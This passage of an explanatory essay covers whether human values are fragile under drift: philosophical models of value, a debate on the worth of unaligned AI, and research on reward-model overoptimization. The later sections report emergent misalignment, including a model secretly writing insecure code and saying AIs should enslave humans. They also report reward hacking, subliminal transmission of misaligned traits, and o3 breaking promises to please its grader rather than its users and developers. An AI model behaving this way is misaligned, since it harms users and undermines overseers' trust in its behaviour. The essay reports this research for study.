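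Or people might become slightly too impatient. Suppose that people in 2100 care 2% less about each year than about the year before it. They would give up half a unit of value in every year from 2300 onward to gain one extra unit in 2101, because they would count all those later losses as less than half a unit in total. Someone who cared equally about every year would count a loss of about half a million units over a million years.

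People with exactly today's values could make any of these mistakes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think people already make comparable ones. Tens of billions of factory-farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most of the gains in human wellbeing. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million killings a year, while cosmopolitans point to millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These examples show that many people can live comfortably with what others consider a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about how much value is missing, because someone can be appalled by factory farming and still think the world has kept most of its value.

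Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a psychological explanation of why utopia seems so close. People often imagine that one more improvement would make their lives nearly ideal, then get it and want something else. They might get used to common-sense utopia too, and see how much better things could be. But people also stop noticing good things once they are used to them, so a utopia might still be as valuable as it first appeared even after it came to seem ordinary.

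### Multiplying five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Their toy model multiplies *N* factors, each of which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

When the value of a future is the product of several factors, one bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In one example, six factors average 0.78, but because one of them is only 0.03, their product is 0.021.

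With five independent factors, the average future scores (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. They take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future. The second column below shows their results. The last column shows what happens if all five factors rise and fall together, so that a future scoring 0.75 on one scores 0.75 on all.

| Future | Independent factors | Factors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.03 | 0.17 |
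| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.995 |
| 75th as a share of the 99.9th | 7% | 24% |

The assumption that the factors are independent therefore accounts for much of the pessimism. Under Forethought's usual, stricter benchmark of the 99.99th percentile, about 0.6% of futures are mostly great if the factors are independent and about 13% if they move together. In the discussion beneath *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse noted that linking the factors raises the expected value of the future even if none of them improves on average. Nobody has measured how strongly they are linked, but some linkage seems likely, because a society that deliberates well would probably handle many moral questions better than a cruel dictatorship would.

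The result also depends on the range of each factor. If each of five independent factors fell between 0.5 and 1, the average future would be worth about a third of the 99.9th-percentile one, rather than 7%. Much of the disagreement from someone who doubts that value is fragile would be with the model's assumption that every factor can fall almost to zero.

In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that extreme fragility would undermine the case for trying to improve the future. If value depends on very many factors, people who fix a few will still get many others wrong, and might raise the score only from one ten-billionth to one billionth. He thought it more useful to protect worlds in which wealth, knowledge and bargaining would otherwise lead people to get most things right. MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but perhaps not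 if there were five. In the toy model, a hundred independent factors give an average score of less than one part in 10³⁰.

In the model, drift that lowers any factor lowers the whole product. But if unchanged and drifted descendants would each produce a random future from the model, both futures would have the same expected value, and drift would make no difference to value on average. The rarity of highly valuable futures is therefore a reason to fear drift only if our descendants would otherwise have been heading toward one.

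### Which moral views are easygoing

The toy model assumes that the factors multiply, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also take a more systematic approach, classifying moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available.

On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the world can get. The most plausible unbounded views are roughly linear, meaning that twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. On such a view, a mostly-great future must use most of the resources within reach, estimated at about 20 billion galaxies containing 10²² stars. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would score only one 20-billionth, because it is measured against the ideal use of all those galaxies. Yet if each of its stars supported as many people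 as common-sense utopia, it would contain at least 10²² people with superb lives.

A future that uses every galaxy could still fall far short if most of them contain the wrong things. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources probably has a fat tail, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than typical ones. Men's heights have a thin tail, so an average man is almost nine-tenths as tall as the tallest in ten thousand. Wealth, by contrast, has a fat tail. Among the rich, it roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, and in such a distribution the median is about 0.3% of the 99.99th percentile. If uses of matter vary in value as wealth does, even a universe of pleasant lives could miss nearly all the value it could have had.

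Their direct evidence for this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky made a similar claim about the moments before his epileptic seizures, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men exaggerated. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Twice as intense is far less than a thousand times, and an intense experience isn't necessarily a valuable one.

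A better argument is that they need only be unsure how much better the best use of resources is than a typical one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is twice as good and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as good. On average, the best use is then about 1,000 times as good. This argument works well if they are unsure about facts, such as how much joy a mind could feel. If they are unsure which moral view is right, someone could instead fix the value of the best use at 1, and the typical use would then be worth 0.45 on average.

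Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, which is one reason to prefer a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit.

The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilizations, that humanity can change the total only slightly, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose that the universe's value is *x*/(*x* + 1000), where *x* is the amount of good it contains, that other civilizations supply 1,000 units, and that humanity could supply one more. Supplying half a unit would achieve 50.01% of the gain from supplying the whole unit. In practice this view is linear too, and therefore fussy.

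The limit might instead apply only to humanity's contribution. If that limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia could come close to it using the resources of a single star. Whether it does then depends on how the view combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering.

One method is to apply the limit to goods and bads separately and then subtract. Let *g* and *b* be the amounts of good and bad, with one unit equal to what a star system can hold, and let the value be

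*g*/(*g* + 1) − *b*/(*b* + 1).

A perfect civilization around one star scores 0.5. If people settle all 10²² stars and fill all but one of them with good things, the first term is almost 1, but the one bad star brings the total down to just below 0.5, so the future is no longer mostly great. With 99 bad stars, the score falls to 0.01. On this view, small changes in how much descendants care about suffering matter a great deal, while their other tastes hardly matter once there is plenty of good.

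The other method is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to the result. Then a few bad stars make almost no difference, and many futures are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing, but they raise several objections:

- It counts only humanity's contribution, so it can favor one option over another that gives the universe as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.
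- It lets a tiny addition tip the scale. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel out the goods elsewhere, adding common-sense utopia around one star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.
- It handles terrible futures badly. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, then in a very bad world the view can endorse a gamble that risks adding vast suffering. If there is no such limit, it may favor extinction. Suppose the worst future scores −10,000 and the best scores 1. Extinction would then be better than any gamble between those two with more than about a 0.01% chance of the worst.

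A reader proposed a version that avoids the second objection by calculating value as average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had suggested the basic idea long ago, and that the other problems remain, including that near-term extinction would probably still look very good.

These objections are serious, but the fussy views also have awkward implications. A linear view can favor a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction over a guaranteed utopia, and counting goods and bads separately allows one bad star system to spoil an otherwise good universe. A reader who finds those results worse than a tipping scale could reasonably keep the easygoing view.

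Moorhouse and MacAskill reject one method for people who are unsure which view is right, which is to set the best feasible future at 1 on every view and average the scores, weighted by confidence. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally among an unbounded view and two bounded ones, and common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is 0.53, which is mostly great. They object that under this method, an unbounded view would have lost nearly all its influence over choices about outcomes of a known size when astronomers learned around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. They think fairer methods give unbounded views more influence, but they draw no firm conclusion.

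### Variety, and views that resist a score

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have since developed a theory that would support Yudkowsky's verdict on endless replay. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) places all possible kinds of experience on an imaginary map. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and each further experience of a similar kind adds less light. The value of the world is the total brightness of the map. In a toy version with nine cells, endless copies of one life keep the total below 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

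Monoculture therefore does fairly well in the toy version. It does terribly in the full theory, because MacAskill supposes that a nearly perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, each contributing only a tiny part of the total value. He made this assumption partly because it gives plausible results, so the theory shows how a need for variety could make value fragile, but it isn't independent evidence that value is fragile.

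On the saturation view, some drift could make the future better even by the original values. In *The Saturation View: Some Responses*, MacAskill writes that a future full of joyful and very diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human in origin and inspiration. Descendants with strange new values might live kinds of lives that unchanged humans never would. This may conflict with Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile.

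The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the theory can favor making someone's life worse for the sake of variety without making anyone's life better. MacAskill answered that most people would make a similar trade within their own lives, choosing many wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the very best one. A reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that the theory might justify giving up many people's perfect bliss to give one person a tiny new pleasure, if there was already plenty of that kind of bliss. MacAskill considers negative value the biggest difficulty. If suffering also adds less and less, then where there is already enough of one kind, one barely worthwhile life could outweigh any further amount of it.

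Other people reject this kind of scoring. On an incomplete view, a contemplative civilization might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as an adventurous one. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that setting such views aside is a very substantive assumption. Someone who holds one could agree that drift had made the future very different but deny that the future had lost any percentage of its value.

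The philosopher Simon Knutsson rejects a form of aggregation that many theories rely on. He thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone else's suffering, and that a satisfactory theory should not favor doing so. On this view, settling more galaxies cannot make up for the suffering it causes, and common-sense utopia, with its minimal suffering, looks much better than it does to a total utilitarian. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the saturation theory for treating experience as something to measure and add up, and argues that value lies in people's own efforts to work out what is worth caring about. If that is right, descendants who reached quite different answers from ours might still keep much of what matters, provided they remained free to look for those answers.

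### Would a utilitarian miss human values?

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett disputed that total utilitarians who want a universe full of happy beings have good reason to fear AIs that don't share human preferences. He argued that utilitarianism gives no special weight to human preferences, so what matters is whether the AIs would be conscious, or would have preferences they could satisfy.

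Barnett thought the AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately, and leading theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that machines could also do. The AIs might also enjoy achieving their goals, even if those goals were odd. He sees no great moral difference between a human's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip.

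Nor did he expect humans to fill the universe with happiness on purpose. Few people are total utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild habitats whether or not the animals there are happy, and no country has adopted the drastic measures to raise birth rates that a strict utilitarian might favor. AIs trained largely on human writing would probably pick up human moral concepts, perhaps without all of the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. He concluded that, from a purely utilitarian standpoint, the value of aligning AI was very uncertain and plausibly close to zero. (He thought alignment was clearly valuable for people alive today.)

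In reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett about where value would come from. He expected nearly all of it to come from people who deliberately try to create it, and very little as a side effect of economic activity. If the value of different uses of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, this could be true even if such people controlled few resources. Suppose that 1% of resources goes to a use 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one. That 1% would produce 10 units of value and the other 99% would produce 0.99, so the 1% would account for about 91% of the total. Value drift that ended this use would destroy most of the value, even if everyone else stayed just as happy.

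Barnett answered that a mind that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that makes others blissful out of kindness. Greenblatt replied mainly that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, and that ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient way to turn galaxies into happiness. Even two minds that both wanted to create good experiences might disagree so much about which were best that one would judge the other's efforts to be worth a hundredth of its own.

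Greenblatt also roughly guessed that leaving the future to other humans would reduce its value, by his own standards after reflection, by a factor of 5 to 20, and that leaving it to unaligned AIs would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. If we compare the low end of one range with the low end of the other, and the high end with the high end, an AI-run future would be worth about a fifth to a quarter as much as a human-run one. That would be a severe loss, but well short of Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth". It is close to Christiano's guess of 25%, though none of these numbers is based on data.

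Another commenter put the case against Barnett more starkly. Suppose there are a million possible sets of moral values, and a future human civilization will give equal weight to a thousand of them, including yours. Your values then get a thousandth of the weight. If an unaligned AI's values are a random sample from the same million, yours get an expected weight of a millionth, which is a thousand times less. The loss is this large because the example assumes the AI's values are sampled at random. If the AI also gave equal weight to a thousand sets, and training on human writing gave yours an even chance of being among them, the expected loss would be only half.

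Barnett replied that the same reasoning would apply to our grandchildren. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago, so if it is a fragile accident, future humans may abandon it too. The commenter agreed that this would be bad, but expected future humans to have more in common with him than an AI would. He also thought that utilitarians exist partly because humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which AIs might lack. His reply seems right for drift over a few generations, but descendants who had redesigned their emotions would be closer to Barnett's AIs.

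### One descendant, three verdicts

Barnett's argument covers both utilitarians who value happiness and those who value satisfied preferences, and these two groups can disagree about how good the same life is. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well when the person is happy, while preference theorists think it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

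Imagine a distant descendant named Mira who lives in almost constant delight. She has no close friends and isn't curious about the world. Most of all, she wants a garden she designed on a faraway moon to outlive her. An accident destroys it, and she never finds out.

A hedonist would say Mira has a superb life. A preference theorist would normally say it went badly in the respect that mattered most to her, even though she never knew. An objective-list theorist would give her credit for her joy and perhaps for creating the garden, but not for friendship or knowledge. How low her life scored would again depend on whether the theorist adds or multiplies the items.

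If the garden survives instead, the preference theorist thinks that Mira's life went very well, while the hedonist's judgment doesn't change. Suppose instead that she is anxious and driven, but has loyal friends, understands a great deal and gets most of what she wants. The preference and objective-list theorists would think well of this life, and the hedonist would think it much worse than the first.

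Hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists therefore have different reasons to worry about drift. A hedonist can accept descendants who no longer care about friendship, as long as they feel just as good without it. Someone who counts only the satisfied preferences of whoever exists at the time can accept descendants who want entirely different things, provided they get them. If the wishes of people alive today about the distant future also count, drift would frustrate some of those wishes, but people alive today could be a tiny minority of everyone who ever lives. An objective-list theorist has the most reason to worry about a change in what people care about, because people rarely keep up friendships or pursue knowledge without caring about them.

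Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that today the three theories mostly have the same practical implications, since money, education and health tend to help people on all of them. They expect the theories to diverge once people can design new kinds of minds. A future full of blissful machines with no autonomy or personal growth might be nearly perfect to a hedonist and nearly worthless to an objective-list theorist. The disagreement should be much smaller for descendants whose minds still resemble ours.

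But even the hedonist might not want a universe full of people like Mira. On a linear view, the hedonist would have to compare her with whatever produces the most joy from the same resources. If that were a program running on a computer the size of a sugar cube, a universe where every life was superb could still score close to zero by comparison.

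## Experiments on machine-learned values under pressure

Grace's guess that learned values would resemble a slightly blurry face started a long argument in the replies to her essay. Wentworth replied that values that are close together for a neural network may not be close together for a person. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that machine learning was good at learning which things are similar. He argued that networks trained on photographs make odd mistakes because photographs capture too little of the world. A system that could also touch and hear things, and see what happened when it acted, would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and he thought a match between human and machine concepts would be of little use for AI safety if nobody could verify it. Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen,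 not guaranteeing it.

Another commenter proposed finding the image that a classifier scores as most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. If it does, by analogy the best possible future according to learned values might be pretty good by our own values.

### The most catlike image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already run a version of this test in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for the images that two classifiers would label with the greatest confidence. One classifier recognized handwritten digits, and the other recognized 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. The search started with random pixels, altered some of them, and kept an altered image whenever it raised the classifier's confidence. For every digit, it took fewer than 50 rounds to find images that looked like static to people but that the classifier labelled as that digit with at least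 99.99% confidence. The photograph classifier was harder to fool, but after 20,000 rounds the search had found images for 45 categories that scored at least 99% confidence.

The researchers then searched among images made of regular shapes and repeated patterns. Median confidence reached 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but people would not have recognized the objects without being told what they were. Many of the images contained a clue. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea. Red stitching is enough to distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, so an image could score highly without the rest of the ball. A concept learned from more than a million photographs failed under this search much as a careless written definition would.

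The search could have found recognizable pictures, because the same pattern-making method produced objects that both people and the classifier recognized when people on a website chose which images to breed from. Retraining the digit classifier to reject the fooling images gave little protection, because the search still found new ones after many rounds.

Changing how the classifier learns can change the result. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to give the right label even when someone has altered the image slightly to mislead it, so it can't rely on details too faint for people to notice. When the researchers altered a random blur to raise the classifier's score for a category, they usually got a realistic picture of that category. The classifier labeled only about 45% of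 ordinary photographs correctly, so accuracy on ordinary cases was a poor guide to how well the concept would survive maximization. The researchers also limited how far the image could move from the starting blur, which probably helped.

Santurkar and colleagues ran into a small case of the same problem when they measured the quality of their generated images. The images scored higher than those of a leading image generator on one common measure (259 against 233) but far worse on another (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Scores on the first measure are higher for images that a classifier labels confidently. The researchers had made their images by maximizing a classifier's score, and they suspected that this had inflated the result.

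Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed how they searched for images that a model scores highly, without retraining the model. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise that CLIP scored as an almost perfect match. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of color up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers at once while shifting the picture around and adding random noise. This produced recognizable scenes of a volcano erupting in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night.

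CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in an image to 512, so natural scenes and static can score equally well as matches for a description, and the search method determines which of them turns up. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, a 2026 paper, adopted the layered method because unrestricted pixel searches tend to exploit the quirks of one particular model. Even with the layered method, Fort and Whitaker had to penalize writing in the image, because the search otherwise tended to spell out the words of the request.

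Programs that generate convincing faces avoid the problem because they sample from the range of faces they have learned rather than maximizing anything. Soares was therefore unimpressed by them and wanted to see whether the most facelike image possible would look human. A defender of Grace suggested that an AI could plan the way image generators draw, by combining a model of realistic futures with a score for how good each one is. A critic replied that staying close to the familiar favors typical futures over better ones, and that most good futures would probably look very strange to us.

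Grace's prediction does well when a network only has to produce typical examples of a concept, and badly when a search can consider any possible output. Descendants who adapted existing ways of life would be more like the face generators, while those who considered every possible arrangement of matter would be more like the pixel search. For the second group, even a good understanding of what their ancestors valued might not be enough to preserve it.

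### The best answer according to a learned judge

Chatbot developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned approximation of what people prefer, so it is closer to a set of values than a cat detector is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a chatbot is optimized harder for an approximation of human judgment. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them, and its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized the chatbot for the proxies' scores,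 either by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest or through reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the chatbot itself.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *R* is the change in the gold score, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors cancel those gains sooner. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers fitted the first formula to searches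 of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

The starting level is the original chatbot's average score. A run that falls back to it has lost everything it gained, but its answers are, on average, no worse than the original chatbot's. Value fragility would require a fall to almost nothing, and the formulas were not tested nearly that far.

A fall isn't inevitable for every imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every score by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so pursuing it can do no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, however, describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors are concentrated among the answers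 it scores highest, as the theorems on heavy-tailed errors would suggest.

Larger reward models and more data raised the peak in the 2022 experiments, and researchers have since measured how far this can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simple model the achievable gain is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Searching further helps only until *K* reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. After that, the learned judge has no more information to offer.

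They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*). If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but gains proportional to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. So better knowledge of people's preferences postpones the fall, but postponing it further takes rapidly growing amounts of data. The experiment did not address how deep the fall would be.

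Collecting new feedback during training helps more. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model over four rounds, each time on new comparisons between answers from the latest chatbot. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, several versions of the method kept the score above that level even when the chatbot had moved a long way. Pooling the data from all the rounds worked best, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

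They also compared ways of starting each new round. Restarting from the original chatbot was the most reliable. The latest version often failed to recover from earlier damage, even with a better reward model to learn from. The chatbot was small, with 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model made recovery easier. Still, if the same is true of societies, preserving some record or community with the original values would help, because people whose values had drifted might not be able to return to them simply by learning what their ancestors wanted.

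Training a model with a more accurate judge does not always produce better results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using judge models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold-standard ratings. Larger judges usually led to higher-rated stories, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold-standard model more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the writer reached a higher peak rating when trained with judges that answered immediately. In one series, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

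In one of the settings where the quick judge did better, 94% of the winning writer's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold ratings compared stories, so each story could rate highly even if the collection was monotonous. A future could go wrong in the same way if its inhabitants judged each life separately and didn't value variety between lives. The gold model may also have been biased. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two groups of stories in two settings, it favored the quick judges' writers in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

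Newer systems can still go badly wrong when the reward is poor. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to cite more authorities and use more legal jargon, and its reward rose. On a test of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only 4. Its accuracy started to drop within the first tenth of training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), neither a better reward nor a larger model was enough by itself, but combining them reduced the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) to 11.9%.

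### When one change spreads

These experiments mostly measure quality with a single score. Human values have many components, and their fragility depends partly on whether those components drift separately or together.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. But when the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes recommended dangerous acts or said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

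The most informative part of the experiment was a control that used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so the code by itself was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and applied it elsewhere.

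Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and largely controlled whether the model gave misaligned answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's usual behavior.

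Because the model's values are linked, drift can affect many of them at once, and small declines in many components can multiply into a large loss. But the links also make repair easier. If the model had acquired dozens of separate bad values, a few hundred examples would probably not have fixed them all.

It is less clear how far this applies to human values. Language models trained on the writings of millions of people learn, among other things, which attitudes tend to go together in a character. Training on sabotage may make a villainous character more likely to appear without changing anything as deep as a person's values. Even the altered GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time. People's values are also linked, but someone who starts cutting corners at work doesn't usually start praising tyrants.

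Ordinary training can have much milder effects. In a 2025 study, Mehar Bhatia and colleagues traced what they called value drifts in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by recording whether the models' answers on contested topics such as immigration were supportive, opposed or neutral. Developers usually train a model first to imitate example answers, and then on people's choices between answers. In the study, the first stage largely set the models' values, and the second rarely changed them much. When the researchers built a set of choices that clearly favored certain values, its effect on the models' values depended on the training method.

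So we can't predict how far a model's values will move from the amount of training alone. The change also depends on when the training happens, what the examples imply about the character behind them, and the training method. However, Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions, and a model could change its opinion on immigration without changing what it cares about.

### What models pass on to other models

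Developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which is roughly analogous to inheritance. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. This copy said its favorite animal was the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. Training on numbers written by a misaligned model also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

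The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If teacher and student begin with the same internal settings, a small step of training on the teacher's output makes the student more like the teacher in general, whatever the output is about. The lists contained no message about owls that another reader could have decoded.

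Yudkowsky argued that a valuable future requires detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals, and a trait can evidently be inherited in detail without anyone describing it. This supports Grace's suspicion that values may be hard to write down without being equally hard to pass on. But the process copied bad traits as readily as harmless ones, and it worked only between closely related models. Ems copied from the same brain might be similar enough for something like this to happen, but humans and an AI with a different design would not be.

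Small errors may also accumulate over many generations. Jérémy Perez and colleagues studied this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, a 2024 paper in which each model received a text from the previous one, rewrote it and passed it on. Properties of the text such as toxicity and positivity tended to move toward particular levels. This tendency was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, such as asking a model to continue a story instead of rephrasing it, and it was stronger for toxicity than for length.

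Such a pull compounds over generations. If each generation kept 99% of the previous one's concern for some good, only 37% would be left after 100 generations, and almost none after 1,000. If the errors were random, some would cancel out. If they pulled toward a stable level, the drift would eventually stop there, and the future would depend on whether that level was good.

Rare traits are especially vulnerable. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the output of the last, unusual cases disappear first and the output becomes narrower, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models could avoid this if each generation also kept learning from the original human data. Human societies do something similar when they keep reading old books. The finding also agrees with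 what Wolf and colleagues found about starting points.

### Learning to please the grader

A lineage of minds could also appear to keep its values when it has come to care about approval instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one that seeks a high score, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

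The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted should have broken the promise more often when the leadership favored finishing the task.

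How often o3 broke its promise depended on what it had learned the grader rewarded, and reinforcement learning strengthened this effect. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

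The method seems to measure what it should. When the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please users, leaders or graders, it identified the right authority in a test on short Python tasks. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

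These were unfinished models in coding tasks that resemble their training, and Højmark and colleagues do not claim that the results hold elsewhere. Their test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The late version's 9% is encouraging in one respect, because that version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty would score well. But its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, so we can't infer from good behavior under supervision what such a model would do with a flawed grader or none.

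Approval starts as a means to other things, so this may be a real example of a means becoming an end, which can do great damage in mathematical models. People are prone to it too. A civil servant might work honestly for decades only because of the auditors, and a civilization of such people could keep every outward sign of its ancestors' values until the auditing stopped.

### From models to descendants

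The largest search in the 2022 experiments chose the best of 60,000 answers, equivalent to settling about 16 yes-or-no questions. A civilization that settled 100 such questions about its future would be choosing among about 10³⁰ possibilities. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior more than picking the best of many answers does, but it too starts from a model that imitates people, and developers usually stop it when the results get worse. We therefore can't extrapolate the curves to a mind that controls galaxies, and the fact that most losses so far have been mild is only weak evidence that value is robust.

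The numbers also don't translate into Forethought's scale. A gold score measures whether one answer is better than another, so even a precise estimate of how far it fell would not show what share of a future's value had been lost.

The general lesson about search seems more likely to transfer. It did not depend on the classifiers being unintelligent, since the same models contained enough information to produce either static or a convincing picture of Cambridge. Any mind that relies on learned values could face the same problem when it considers options very different from those it learned from. For descendants, as for these models, the danger should be smaller if they stay near familiar options, keep asking for new judgements and can return to an earlier starting point.

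In these experiments, the researchers could see the gold score fall because they had a standard that the model's training did not change. But human descendants whose own values had drifted would lack such a standard, so they would see only the proxy score rise.

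## Differences among living people as a test

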